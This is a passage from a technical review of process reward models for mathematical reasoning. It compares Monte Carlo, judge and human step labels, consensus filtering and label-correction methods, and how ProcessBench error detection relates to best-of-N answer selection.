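Suppose the policy model writes two solutions for simplifying 16/64. One cancels the sixes and gets the correct answer, 1/4. The other makes a less obvious error and gets 1/3, which is wrong. A good validity model gives both low scores, but it may well score the second higher because its error is harder to detect. A good usefulness model scores the first higher. Best-of-N evaluation counts the usefulness model's choice as a success and the validity model's as a failure, even though both solutions are invalid. On ProcessBench, the usefulness model does worse because it doesn't flag the cancellation as an error.

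Zhang and colleagues give essentially this explanation. They manually checked a sample of solutions with correct answers from the same policy model and found flawed reasoning in a substantial share of them, more often on harder problems. They argue that a reward model that gives high scores to such solutions gets an inflated best-of-N score.

One test of this tolerance used the ProcessBench solutions that reach the right answer through at least one wrong step. The model trained on Math-Shepherd identified the error in 3.8% of these cases, and the model trained on PRM800K in 38.2%. Both figures are averages that weight four sets equally, although GSM8K has only seven cases and Omni-MATH has 259. Weighting every case equally instead gives about 3.6% and 33.4%, so the gap remains large.

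The next table compares how well models find errors in flawed solutions with right answers and in all flawed solutions, to check whether a right answer makes an error harder to find. On the easier sets, most flawed solutions have wrong answers. The table omits GSM8K because it has only seven flawed solutions with right answers, which is too few for a comparison.

| Test set | Cases with right answer | Math-Shepherd model: right answer / all flawed | PRM800K model: right answer / all flawed |
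|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 94 | 9.6% / 18.9% | 50.0% / 48.0% |
| OlympiadBench | 161 | 4.3% / 7.4% | 31.7% / 35.7% |
| Omni-MATH | 259 | 1.2% / 4.0% | 28.2% / 29.8% |

The PRM800K model found errors about equally often whether the final answer was right or wrong. The Math-Shepherd model's detection rate was between 42% and 70% lower when the answer was right. One would expect this pattern if the PRM800K model scores validity and the Math-Shepherd model scores usefulness. However, the Math-Shepherd model is also poor at finding errors of any kind, so its low detection rate there doesn't come only from giving high scores to invalid steps that lead to right answers.

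Better error detection doesn't necessarily improve answer selection, even when language models judge the solutions directly. QwQ-32B-Preview has an F1 of 71.5% on ProcessBench, compared with 61.2% for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. When each judge marked the steps and picked the solution with the largest share of correct ones, best-of-8 accuracy was 65.3% for QwQ and 65.5% for Qwen2.5. When they instead compared solutions two at a time in a knockout tournament, accuracy rose to 67.6% and 66.6%, so changing the procedure made more difference than changing the judge.

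### When the last step decides

Zhang and colleagues also looked at where reward models give their lowest score. A very low score on one step pulls down both the product and the minimum of the step scores, so that step largely determines whether a solution can win. If four steps score 0.95, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.20, the product is 0.15. Changing the last score to 0.95 raises the product to 0.73.

Four published models, Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B, Skywork-PRM-7B and two versions of EurusPRM, each gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of responses. The final step usually states the answer, so in those cases the model chooses among solutions much as an outcome reward model would. Zhang and colleagues blame developers' reliance on best-of-N, because optimizing for a test that grades only answers turns a process reward model into an outcome reward model.

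The labels could produce the same pattern without any such optimization. In a solution that gradually goes wrong, the values might be 0.75, 0.50, 0.25 and finally 0 once the wrong answer is written, so a perfect value model gives the last step its lowest score. In a solution with the right answer, the last value is 1, so the lowest score falls earlier. A perfect value model would therefore give its lowest score to the final step in most wrong solutions. Even the majority vote was wrong on about a third of the problems in this test, so a proportion near 40% isn't far from what accurate value scores would give. At least three of the four models learned from answers, through Monte Carlo labels or a model trained on whole solutions.

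An outcome reward model can also find some of the errors in individual reasoning steps. The researchers used Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, which was trained to score whole solutions, to score each successive prefix of the ProcessBench solutions. Its F1 was 38.9%, higher than that of several published process reward models and close to the 40.1% of the team's Monte Carlo model. It has about ten times as many parameters, so the comparison favours it. Still, the result suggests that Monte Carlo step labels may add little to a model's ability to find errors beyond what it can learn from whole solutions.

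### Multiplying scores or reading the last one

The best-of-8 results above all use the product of the step scores. For validity scores, there is a good reason to multiply. Let $C_t$ be the event that step $t$ is valid. By the chain rule of probability,

$$\Pr(C_1, \ldots, C_n) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \Pr(C_t \mid C_1, \ldots, C_{t-1}).$$

Labels that stop at the first error teach a model to estimate the probability that a step is valid given that every earlier step is, because every labelled step follows an error-free prefix. Multiplying these estimates gives the model's estimate of the probability that the whole solution is free of error, without assuming that errors at different steps are independent. The lowest step estimate is an upper limit on that product.

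Value scores behave differently. Let $V_t$ be the value after step $t$. Then

$$V_t = \mathbb{E}\left[V_{t+1} \mid x, s_{1:t}\right],$$

where the expectation is over the next step the policy model might write. The value at step $t$ already averages over everything that could follow. Once the next step is on the page, $V_{t+1}$ is the better informed estimate and replaces it. Multiplying the two counts the same risk twice. If the value stays at 0.5 for four steps, the chance of a right answer is 0.5, but the product is 0.06.

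Which of these two invented solutions is the better choice depends on what the scores measure:

| Solution | Step scores | Product | Minimum | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.30, 0.50, 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.30 | **0.95** |
| Y | 0.80, 0.80, 0.60 | **0.38** | **0.60** | 0.60 |

If the scores measure validity, Y is the better choice, because X probably has a bad first step and Y is more likely to be sound throughout. X is the better choice if they measure value, because its answer is right with probability 0.95 despite the unpromising start.

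Zhang and colleagues conclude from their tests that using the last step's score works significantly better for models trained on Monte Carlo labels, while the product or minimum of the step scores suits models trained on judge or human labels. Their full results only partly support this. The table shows best-of-8 accuracy on solutions by the 7B policy model and a 72B one. The first four reward models were trained on Monte Carlo labels and the fifth on human labels.

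| Reward model | 7B: last | 7B: product | 7B: minimum | 72B: last | 72B: product | 72B: minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 64.1 | 64.2 | **64.5** | 68.0 | **68.1** | 68.0 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | 63.9 | **64.2** | 63.4 | 66.6 | **69.4** | 67.5 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | 63.1 | **64.9** | 63.5 | 67.5 | **69.3** | 67.8 |
| Qwen model trained on Math-Shepherd | **65.4** | 64.3 | 64.9 | 69.3 | **69.5** | 69.4 |
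| Qwen model trained on PRM800K | 64.7 | 64.9 | **65.6** | 68.6 | **69.4** | 69.2 |

For the Monte Carlo models, using the last score gives better results than using the product in only one of eight comparisons. Much of the last score's deficit comes from MMLU STEM, a multiple-choice test. With solutions by the 72B policy model, for example, RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B scored 67.1% on that test using the last score and 83.4% using the product. Without MMLU STEM, the last score does better in six of the eight, but mostly by less than a point. Perhaps these models are bad at judging a final step that only names an option, though the experiments didn't test this.

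The rule also affects the comparison between label types. With the 7B policy model, the two Qwen models in the table score 64.3% and 64.9% if both use the product. If each uses its best rule, they score 65.4% and 65.6%. Picking the best rule after seeing the results inflates both scores, but a gap this small is still almost no evidence of which labels are better.

Researchers often choose the rule for combining step scores by the form of the model's output rather than by what the scores mean. Jia and colleagues multiplied the scores of models trained as yes-or-no classifiers, including one trained on Math-Shepherd's usefulness labels, and took the minimum for models that output other real-valued scores. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that reading only the last score of a value model has the drawback of no longer using step-by-step scores.

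### Thresholds and soft labels

Zhang and colleagues trained models on 3 million samples with hard Monte Carlo labels, raising the cut-off from the usual one success in eight completions to as many as seven in eight. Performance on both tests fell as the cut-off rose.

The lenient rule probably works better because most steps are valid, even in many solutions that end badly. It lets in invalid steps like "16/64 = 1/3", but a strict rule throws out many valid ones. For a valid step with a value of 0.25 in a hard problem, the lenient rule gives a bad label about 10% of the time, while a rule that requires more than half of the completions to succeed gives one about 97% of the time. An invalid step with the same value gets bad labels at the same rates, so no cut-off can separate the two.

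The team also compared hard labels with soft ones. The difference was small on the raw 3 million samples, as Math-Shepherd had reported. When the team kept only the half of the data on which a judge agreed about the position of the first error, hard labels did substantially better on both tests.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the soft labels' worse results to their dependence on later steps and their sampling error. The filtering suggests a more specific reason. Once a judge has confirmed the position of the first error, a hard label of 1 means that the step is probably valid. The soft label for the same step may still be 0.375, because five of the eight completions went wrong later. A model that learns to output 0.375 for valid steps will report errors in flawless solutions if the cut-off at test time is 0.5. On this reading, the experiment shows that hard labels are better for learning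 validity but leaves open whether they are better for estimating usefulness.

### Whether the two abilities go together

Lee and Hockenmaier used the same published results to plot each reward model's ProcessBench F1 against its best-of-N accuracy, to see whether models that judge validity well also judge utility well. They report an R² of 0.69 and describe the relationship as weaker than the one between validity and coherence. R² is the share of the variation in one measure that a straight-line fit to the other accounts for, so 0.69 would mean that models good at one test tend to be good at the other. The wording leaves some doubt about which of the two relationships the number describes, but it is very likely the one between validity and utility, because the published scores for the eleven process reward models in the Qwen team's main tables give an R² of 0.70 for that relationship.

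That figure depends heavily on which models are in the plot:

| Models included | Number | R² | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All process reward models in the main tables | 11 | 0.70 | Positive |
| The same without the Qwen team's two released models | 9 | 0.11 | Positive |
| Qwen team's Monte Carlo, judge and human models | 3 | 0.94 | Negative |

The two released models, which were trained on the filtered data, score far higher than the others on both tests and account for nearly all of the correlation between F1 and best-of-8 accuracy. Among the other nine models, F1 barely predicts best-of-8 accuracy. The three models from the controlled comparison show an even stronger correlation, but it is negative. Three points are too few to trust, and the models' best-of-8 scores differ only slightly.

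The correlation also rests on only eleven models, so a 95% interval for R² would run from roughly 0.2 to 0.9 even if they were a random sample. They aren't, because several share a base model or training data. They also differ in size, not just in labels, and a larger model trained on more data will probably do better on both tests whatever its labels measure. The correlation could therefore appear even if validity and usefulness are quite separate things to learn. Lee and Hockenmaier themselves point out that a high correlation between two criteria doesn't mean they are the same.

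They conclude more broadly that the two criteria are complementary and that considering both makes evaluations more robust. The two released models are consistent with this conclusion, but the correlation is not evidence for it.

### Results from 2026

In *GPRM*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write an analysis of each step before giving a verdict, instead of using a scoring layer. The model's input includes its verdicts on earlier steps and the steps that come later. They trained it first on a stronger model's analyses of solutions with deliberately inserted errors, and then on hard examples from PRM800K. In November 2026, the 14-billion-parameter version had the highest ProcessBench score of the process reward models in their comparison. That comparison did not include the Qwen team's released models, which the next table adds.

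| Model | Main source of labels | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, prompted as a judge | None for this task | 87.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B (2025) | Monte Carlo and judge in agreement | 78.3% |
| GPRM-14B (2026) | Stronger model's analyses, PRM800K | 75.8% |
| GPRM-4B (2026) | Stronger model's analyses, PRM800K | 74.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B (2025) | Monte Carlo and judge in agreement | 73.5% |
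| Qwen model trained on PRM800K (2025) | Human | 56.5% |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | Monte Carlo | 31.5% |

GPRM gets better results from a small model, but its best score is lower than a score from January 2025. A general reasoning model from 2024 still scores well above every specialized model in the table.

Zhang, Jiao and colleagues report that a model put the first error at the wrong step in 37.6% of cases without access to later steps, and in 15.7% with it. They attribute much of the improvement to exploratory steps that look wrong at first but that later reasoning builds on and confirms. Using later steps requires no extra generation when the solution is already complete, but in a search the policy model must first finish every candidate. It also reintroduces usefulness into the verdict, since one of the model's four checks is whether later steps make reasonable use of the current one.

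On PRMBench, which tests for nine kinds of fault, GPRM-14B scores 74.6% and Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B scores 47.0%. PRMBench is built from PRM800K, so Pisano and Navigli exclude any model trained on PRM800K from their PRMBench comparison. The same rule would exclude GPRM, so its ProcessBench result is a more reliable measure.

Newer tests extend step verification beyond written mathematics:

- VisualProcessBench covers problems with images. According to *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026), it has 2,866 samples with 26,950 human step labels. The evaluation leaves out neutral steps, which avoids having to decide whether a harmless but unhelpful step counts as correct.
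- *LSR-Ben* (2026) asks for the first error in logical and scientific reasoning, across nine subdomains.
- *SAPO* (2026) adds a first-error test for code alongside one for grade-school mathematics, with labels from GPT-4o.
- Agent Error Bench asks for the earliest mistake in an agent's actions, such as shopping on a website. GPRM-14B finds it in 54.0% of cases, compared with 45.0% for the best method based on GPT-4.1.

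Scores on such tests depend on the cut-off that turns a step score into a verdict. For models with real-valued scores, Jia and colleagues chose the cut-off that gave the highest F1 on the MATH part of ProcessBench, which favors those models on that part. *LSR-Ben* sets the cut-off on separate development problems, which is fairer. Scores also depend on the task. In logic problems with deliberately corrupted steps, *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) found that locating the first error was substantially harder for models than classifying single steps as valid or invalid.

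Models trained on plain Monte Carlo labels are still bad at finding errors. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (September 2026), a model trained on automatically generated pseudo-labels had a very low F1 on ProcessBench, and the Qwen team's released model remained the strongest overall. The researchers conclude that step annotations are still particularly important for this test.

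The reversal between the two tests has held up less well. Xie, Xu and colleagues trained three models on the same 128,000 solutions, starting from Monte Carlo labels. For the second model, they stopped counting a completion as a success if a judge found that it reached the right answer only by correcting the step being labeled. For the third, they also revised labels that differed strongly from the model's own scores. The best-of-8 test used solutions from a 14-billion-parameter policy model and scored each solution by the average of its step scores.

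| Labels | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 30.4% | 71.5% |
| Monte Carlo without self-corrected successes | 44.3% | 74.7% |
| The same, with further revision by the model | 57.4% | 75.9% |

Here both scores rise together. When the plain Monte Carlo model chose among eight solutions, its choice was right less often than the policy model's single most likely answer, which was right 72.7% of the time. Cleaner labels could therefore help on both tests. The best model only matched a majority vote, which scored 75.8%. The models in the Qwen team's comparison were already within two points of the majority vote, so a small preference for lucky solutions could be enough to change their ranking.

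## Using one kind of label to check the other

Monte Carlo labels tend to be wrong about validity when the completing model repairs a bad step or mishandles a good one, while judge labels tend to be wrong when the judge misreads the mathematics. Because these causes differ, if both methods find the first error at the same step, the error is more likely to be there. Zhang and colleagues used this idea, which they call consensus filtering, to choose the training data for the two reward models that the Qwen team released in January 2025.

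### How consensus filtering works

1. Qwen models with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters write six to eight solutions to each of about 500,000 problems with known answers.
2. A model of the same size completes each solution eight times from every step. The Monte Carlo first error is the first step from which no completion reaches the right answer.
3. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, analyses the solution paragraph by paragraph and stops at the first error it finds.
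4. The filter keeps a solution if both methods put the first error at the same step, or if neither finds an error. It deletes all other solutions.

The table applies this procedure to two-step solutions for simplifying 16/64. Each begins with one of steps A to D or with a new step E, "16/64 = 4". The table is based on the assumption that no completion recovers after step E or after a wrong final answer.

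| Solution | Monte Carlo first error | Judge's first error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (divide by 16), then "The answer is 1/4." | None | None | Kept as error-free |
| B ("Both numbers are even"), then "Divide by 16: 1/4." | None | None | Kept as error-free |
| C (cancel the sixes), then "The answer is 1/4." | None | Step 1 | Deleted |
| D ("16/64 = 1/3"), then "The answer is 1/3." | Step 2 | Step 1 | Deleted |
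| E ("16/64 = 4"), then "The answer is 4." | Step 1 | Step 1 | Kept, error at step 1 |

The filter deletes step C because it is useful but invalid. It also deletes step D, because two of the eight completions from that step still reached the correct answer. The reward model trains only on errors from which no completion reached the correct answer and on steps that both methods accept. It gets no examples of steps where the two criteria conflict.

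The filter keeps B with the same label as A, because one success in eight completions is enough. The remaining labels are validity labels that have passed a weak test of usefulness, and they don't show whether a step is padding.

The benefit of the check depends on the final answer. Suppose a six-step solution reaches a wrong answer because of an error at step 3. The judge picks step 3 with probability 0.6 and the Monte Carlo method picks it with probability 0.4, and their mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the other five steps. They agree on the right step 24% of the time and on a wrong one 4.8% of the time. The filter therefore keeps about 29% of such solutions, and 83% of those have the right label.

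When the final answer is right, the Monte Carlo method seldom finds an error, so the filter depends almost entirely on the judge to catch flawed solutions. For example, if 100 solutions to hard problems reach the right answer but half are flawed, the judge might accept 45 of the flawless ones and 25 of the flawed ones. If the Monte Carlo method accepts all 100, the filter keeps 70 solutions as error-free, and 25 of those (36%) contain an error.

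### What the filter achieved

Zhang and colleagues first tried the filter on the 860,000 solutions from their comparison of label types, and it kept about 340,000 (40%). A model trained on these found first errors about as well as the model trained on all the judge labels (ProcessBench F1 of 46.5%) and clearly better than the Monte Carlo model (40.1%). Best-of-8 accuracy barely differed among the three models.

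The filter reduces the amount of training data but not the amount of labelling, because it needs both kinds of label for all 860,000 solutions. Training on the judge's labels alone produced a comparable model without any completions.

It's also unclear whether selecting for agreement made the remaining solutions more valuable. Testing this would require training a model on a random 40% of the judge-labelled solutions, because deleting data at random can do little harm. In *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model for problems with images. When they used a random quarter of the Monte Carlo data instead of all of it, the model's F1 on a human-labelled test fell only from 65.1% to 63.4%.

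Zhang and colleagues used a larger set of solutions for the released models. In a related experiment, the filter kept 1.5 million of 3 million solutions. The table compares the two models against a majority vote and the team's outcome reward model. The best-of-64 column covers a different group of test sets.

| Selector | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8, 7B policy | Best-of-8, 72B policy | Best-of-64, 7B policy |
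|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | – | 66.2% | 70.2% | 56.3% |
| Outcome reward model, 72B | 38.9% | 68.9% | 70.8% | 60.5% |
| Released process reward model, 7B | 73.5% | 67.6% | 69.9% | 56.1% |
| Released process reward model, 72B | 78.3% | 69.3% | 70.7% | 59.2% |

The larger process reward model has twice the F1 of the outcome reward model of the same size, but is no better overall at picking answers. The filtered data evidently taught the models to find errors, but this helped them only a little in picking answers.

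The released models are also much better at finding errors in solutions that reach the right answer. On these ProcessBench cases, the 7B model located 53.9% of first errors and the 72B model 58.1%, compared with 38.2% for the model trained on human labels. These figures weight each test set equally. Weighting each case equally instead widens the gap between the two released models, with about 56% for the 7B model and 66% for the 72B model.

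This result is a little surprising because the filter removes any right-answer solution in which the judge finds an error that the completions overcome. The models probably learned what errors look like from solutions where they led to wrong answers, then recognized similar errors in solutions with right answers. On the MATH part of ProcessBench, the 7B model located 68.1% of first errors in flawed solutions with right answers and 68.0% in all flawed solutions. On Omni-MATH, the figures were 56.0% and 55.2%. The model did noticeably worse on right-answer solutions only on OlympiadBench (48.4% against 55.7%), excluding GSM8K, which has only seven flawed solutions with right answers.

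Both released models also outperform their judge, which has an F1 of 61.2%. This weakens the objection that judge labels merely copy a stronger model's abilities. Filtering for agreement with the Monte Carlo labels may have removed many of the judge's mistakes, although a model can sometimes average out random mistakes in its training labels without filtering.

### Whether combining the labels made the difference

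The amount of data alone can't explain the released models' scores. The team's model trained on 860,000 solutions with plain Monte Carlo labels had an F1 of 40.1%, and one trained on Monte Carlo labels from the larger collection had 40.2%. Without the judge, the extra data evidently made almost no difference to error detection.

The missing comparison is a model trained on the judge's labels for the larger collection, without filtering for agreement between the methods. If that model also scored above 70%, the gain would come from the judge and the larger dataset. If it scored much lower, the gain would come from the filter. The experiment with 860,000 solutions favours the first explanation, because the judge alone did about as well there, but that result may not hold with several times as much data.

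Lee and Hockenmaier cite the filter's success as evidence that validity and utility are complementary. They describe the filter as selecting samples with high scores on both criteria, but it also keeps solutions like E, in which both methods find an error. Their survey adds no experiments, so its conclusion is no stronger than Zhang and colleagues' results. Those results make it plausible that one labelling method can catch the other's mistakes, but they can't show that a reward model should weigh both criteria, because every step in the filtered data has a single agreed label.

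Zhang and colleagues think search needs both criteria. When the 72B model chose the best of eight candidates at every step, average accuracy was 66.6%. The outcome reward model did almost as well, at 66.5%, just by picking among eight finished solutions. They point out that the candidate step most likely to be correct may not lead to the answer, and suggest combining correctness scores with value estimates.

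### Correcting labels instead of deleting solutions

Consensus filtering discards half or more of the solutions, including many whose labels conflict for an understandable reason. Xie, Xu and colleagues keep the solutions and correct the labels instead. Without checking the mathematics, their judge reads each completion that reaches the right answer and decides whether a later step explicitly revises or rejects the step being labelled. If so, the completion counts as a failure for that step. By the usual rule, the step then gets a label of 1 if any successful completion remains.

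Both successes after step D came from rechecking the division, so they now count as failures and D's label falls to 0. Step C keeps its label of 1 because no completion corrects the cancelled sixes.

| First step | Plain Monte Carlo | Consensus filtering | Correction for later repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Divide both numbers by 16 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B. "Both numbers are even" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C. Cancel the sixes | 1 | Deleted | 1 |
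| D. "16/64 = 1/3" | 1 | Deleted | 0 |

Xie, Xu and colleagues compared the corrected labels with human labels from PRM800K and found that about three in ten still disagreed. With a 7B judge, correction raised accuracy from 61.0% to 68.2% when a general-purpose 7B model wrote the completions, and from 66.5% to 69.3% when the completions came from the 7B mathematics model that produced the team's training labels. A 14B judge did only slightly better, at 71.0% and 70.3%.

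The second stage uses the reward model's own scores to revise the labels. If $r$ is the model's score for a step and $y$ its current label, the new label is

$$y' = \begin{cases} r & \text{if } |r - y| > \delta \\ y & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The researchers retrained the model after each of three rounds, with $\delta$ set to 0.3, 0.2 and then 0.1. In the first round, a step with label 1 and score 0.4 gets the new label 0.4, while one with score 0.8 keeps its label of 1. Relabeling could lower the label of step C if the model has learned from other solutions that such steps are wrong.

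The justification for this stage is that few wrong labels remain, so a strong disagreement probably means the label is wrong. That assumption is optimistic, since three labels in ten still differ from human judgement, and a model could just as easily reinforce its own mistakes. The revision nevertheless accounts for about half of the method's total gain in ProcessBench F1.

Two published examples show the effect on individual steps. In one, a solution treats 481 as prime, although it is 13 × 37. The model trained on plain Monte Carlo labels scored this step 0.89, the model trained on corrected labels scored it 0.43, and the final model scored it 0.36. In the other, the model trained on plain labels gave a correct conversion from base 3 a score of 0.40, while the other two models scored it about 0.90.

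The final model scores well below the released 7B Qwen model's 73.5% on ProcessBench, but nearly matches it in best-of-8 selection, at 75.9% against 76.1%. Xie, Xu and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap to the amount of training data, since they used 128,000 solutions and F1 was still rising each time they added more. Without a model trained on a filtered version of the same solutions, we can't tell whether a judge is more useful for correction or deletion.

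*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) corrects Monte Carlo labels without a judge. It compares the first errors marked by Monte Carlo labels with those marked by humans in ProcessBench. Errors marked too early were usually in problems that the completing model seldom solved. When an error was marked too late, the model had probably been able to repair the real error for a few steps before it began to fail. With a strong completing model, these late labels were concentrated in problems that it usually solved.

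They therefore train only on problems that the model solves often enough from the question alone. For steps close to the apparent first error, they replace the hard label with

$$\min\left(\frac{V(x, s_{1:t})}{V(x, \varnothing)},\ 1\right),$$

which is the success rate after the step divided by the success rate without any steps. For step D this is 0.25/0.75, or 0.33. Dividing by the baseline reduces the penalty on valid steps in problems that the model often fails. With 101,000 solutions labelled by a model of only 1.5 billion parameters, the method produced a reward model about as good as one trained on PRM800K. Adding 97,000 solutions labelled by models with 3 and 7 billion parameters put it ahead on both ProcessBench and best-of-8 selection. Overall, the method raised ProcessBench F1 from 19.9% to 59.1%. Labelling with the small model took 6% of the computation that ordinary Monte Carlo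 labelling requires, partly because the method accepts solutions with right answers without checking their steps. Step C would therefore keep its good label here too.

### Steps that rarely lead to the right answer

Li, Huang and colleagues studied hard labels of 1 based on only a few successful completions. Their dataset had 565,000 solutions to problems that include images, and 16 completions for each step. They trained the same model on three subsets, each a quarter of the data.

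| Subset | Steps labelled wrong | Average success rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 3.6% | 0.86 | 63.4% |
| Lowest average success rates | 12.6% | 0.60 | 64.2% |
| Solutions with both right and wrong steps preferred | 11.0% | 0.72 | 64.7% |

The last two subsets have similar shares of wrong steps, but the one with lower success rates did slightly worse. Li, Huang and colleagues conclude that positive labels with very low success rates act like wrong labels. But the difference is only half a percentage point, and the low-success subset still did better than the random one, presumably because it contained more errors to learn from.

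They also support the conclusion with a probability model. Suppose all success probabilities are equally likely beforehand, and call a positive label unreliable if the true probability is below 0.25. The probability that the label is unreliable is 0.95 after one success in 16 completions and about 0.01 after eight. But "unreliable" here only means that success is unlikely, which is also true of a valid step in a very hard problem.

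A further test shows that these labels aren't all wrong. If they were, changing them to 0 should have raised F1, but F1 fell from 65.1% to 64.3% when a positive label required at least two successes, and to 63.0% when it required three. The researchers infer that low-success steps include both hard valid steps and invalid ones from which a completion happened to reach the correct answer, which counting successes can't separate.

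Their solution is to avoid such steps by ranking whole solutions with the score

$$\big(p(1-p) + 0.05\big)R,$$

where $p$ is the share of steps labelled 1 and $R$ is the average success rate of those steps. A solution with three positive steps out of five and an average success rate of 0.8 scores 0.23. If the average success rate is only 0.2, it scores 0.06. A solution in which every step is positive scores at most 0.05, since it contains no errors to learn from.

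Training on the best-ranked 10% of the data gave an F1 of 65.5%, compared with 65.1% for the full dataset and 62.9% for a random 10%. A second base model needed 25% of the data to match its full-data result. Selecting only for high success rates gave 62.8% with a quarter of the data, which is worse than choosing at random. Like consensus filtering, this method improves the training set by leaving out doubtful solutions, but it needs no judge.

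### Labelling abandoned attempts in long traces

Many newer models write long traces in which they try an approach, find a mistake and start again. The table shows four ways to label a short example in which the model gets a product wrong in the ticket problem and later corrects it. The Monte Carlo column assumes that the model completing the trace also tends to correct the mistake. The last column follows Jia and colleagues' proposal to delete withdrawn claims before judging the prefix.

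| Step | Monte Carlo | Stop at the first error | Label every step | Does an error remain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 8 = 26 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 4 × 5 = 20 | 1 | No label | Unclear | Yes |
| 26 + 20 = 46 | 1 | No label | 0 | Yes |
| Wait, 3 × 8 is 24. | 1 | No label | 1 | No |
| 24 + 20 = 44 | 1 | No label | 1 | No |

Consensus filtering would delete this solution, because the judge stops at the first step and the Monte Carlo labels show no error. For models that routinely correct themselves, the filter would remove many successful solutions, so the reward model would rarely be trained on a correction.

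The "label every step" column comes from *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025). They instruct a judge to mark a step wrong if it builds on an earlier error, and right if it corrects the error or starts a new, error-free approach. These rules don't settle the second step, which is correct but neither corrects the error nor starts a new approach. It should probably count as right, because the calculation doesn't depend on the error.

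Yang and colleagues also tested existing reward models on solutions with right answers. The released 7B Qwen model accepted 98% of solutions without errors and 88% of those with errors that the policy model had corrected. Math-Shepherd's model accepted 79% and 27%. Yang and colleagues count each rejection as a mistake, but under ProcessBench's rule a perfect model would report an error in every solution that contains a corrected one. So 88% is a good result only if the reward model is supposed to judge the solution after its corrections rather than find false steps.

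The rules require a capable model as the judge. Human checkers approved 96.3% of the labels from OpenAI's o1, compared with 72.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 66.8% for GPT-4o. The checkers saw each judge's explanation, which may have made them more likely to agree.

Yang and colleagues trained two models on the same solutions, which contained about 1 million steps, using judge labels for one and Monte Carlo labels for the other. The Monte Carlo labels took 23,040 hours of processor time. On 500 MATH problems, best-of-8 accuracy was 78.6% with judge labels and 75.2% with Monte Carlo labels. When two different models wrote the completions for a sample of solutions, the resulting hard labels agreed on only 79% of steps, and less often in longer solutions.

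Labelling the steps after the first error helped mainly by providing more labels per solution. When the researchers cut each solution off at its first error, best-of-8 accuracy on the MATH problems fell from 78.6% to 76.4%. Accuracy rose to 77.0% when they added more solutions to make up for the lost labels. With 16 or 32 candidates, this truncated data did slightly better than the full traces. The full traces kept a small lead on the harder AIME 2024 problems, but that test has only 30 problems.

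Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonFlux-PRM*, tested whether reward models can recognize good long traces. They had several models each choose 1,000 of 59,000 traces, then trained a 14-billion-parameter language model on each selection. The language model scored 77.0% on the MATH problems when the released 72B Qwen model chose the traces, 68.4% with a random selection, and 78.8% when people chose them. When the Qwen model scored only the tidy final response after each long trace, the result was 77.8%. Zou and colleagues conclude that existing reward models struggle with long traces. That is true of Math-Shepherd's model, whose selection gave 67.8%, but the Qwen model's selection beat the random one by 8.6 points.

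For their own reward model, Zou and colleagues combine three scores for each step: its similarity to the final response, a judge's rating of its soundness, and its coherence with the previous step. An abandoned attempt that isn't reflected in the final response scores low on similarity, but the judge can still rate it highly if its reasoning was sound. The formula gives higher scores more weight, so scores of 0.9 for similarity, 0.2 for soundness and 0.5 for coherence produce a label of 0.62, compared with an ordinary average of 0.53. An invalid step that closely resembles the final response, such as step C, can therefore get a fairly good label.

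## Training one model to give both scores

A single label can't record that step C, which cancels the sixes in 16/64, is both useful and invalid. Consensus filtering deletes the step, and a weighted label like Zou and colleagues' gives it an intermediate score. A reward model with two outputs could give step C a high usefulness score and a low validity score. But best-of-N selection and beam search need a single ranking, so someone still has to choose a formula to combine the two scores.

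### One classifier with three classes

*Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* (2024) trains a model called ReasonEval on PRM800K's human labels and keeps all three classes (positive, neutral and negative). A step's validity score is $p_+ + p_0$ and its redundancy score is $p_0$, where $p_+$ and $p_0$ are the probabilities that the step is positive and neutral. A whole solution gets the lowest validity score and the highest redundancy score among its steps, so one redundant step is enough to mark the solution as redundant.

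Redundancy can never exceed validity under this scheme. A perfect classifier would give step A (divide both numbers by 16) a validity of 1 and a redundancy of 0, and step B ("Both numbers are even") a 1 for both. Steps C and D would get 0 for both. The scheme has no class for steps that are invalid but useful, so ReasonEval can't distinguish the cancelled sixes, which lead to the right answer, from "16/64 = 1/3", which usually doesn't. A and C also get the same redundancy score even though A is valid and C is not, so that score is of little use without the validity score.

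The researchers tested validity on 159 solutions that all reach the right answer, 83 of which contain an error. The ReasonEval model built on the language model Mistral-7B rated a random flawed solution as less valid than a random flawless one 85.1% of the time. Math-Shepherd's reward model, also built on Mistral-7B, did so 77.3% of the time, which is respectable for a model trained only on usefulness labels, since the final answers couldn't reveal which solutions had errors. A ReasonEval model with 34 billion parameters reached 90.8%.

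Redundancy was much harder to detect. On 300 solutions, half of them with a redundant step, the Mistral version ranked a random pair correctly 63.4% of the time, and none of the seven versions did better than 65.6%, where guessing would give 50%. Language models that were better at mathematics also made better judges of validity, but not of redundancy. The researchers attribute the weak results on redundancy to the ambiguity of the concept, and people may well disagree about whether a step like "Both numbers are even" helps.

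### BiRM adds the scores

Chen, He and colleagues (2025), in *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals*, gave their model, BiRM, two separate scoring layers, called heads, on top of one shared language model. One head estimates whether the current step is correct, and the other estimates the value of the prefix. Training minimizes the sum of the two heads' squared errors. At test time, the score of a partial solution is

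$$f(s_t) = g(s_t) + \beta\, h(s_t),$$

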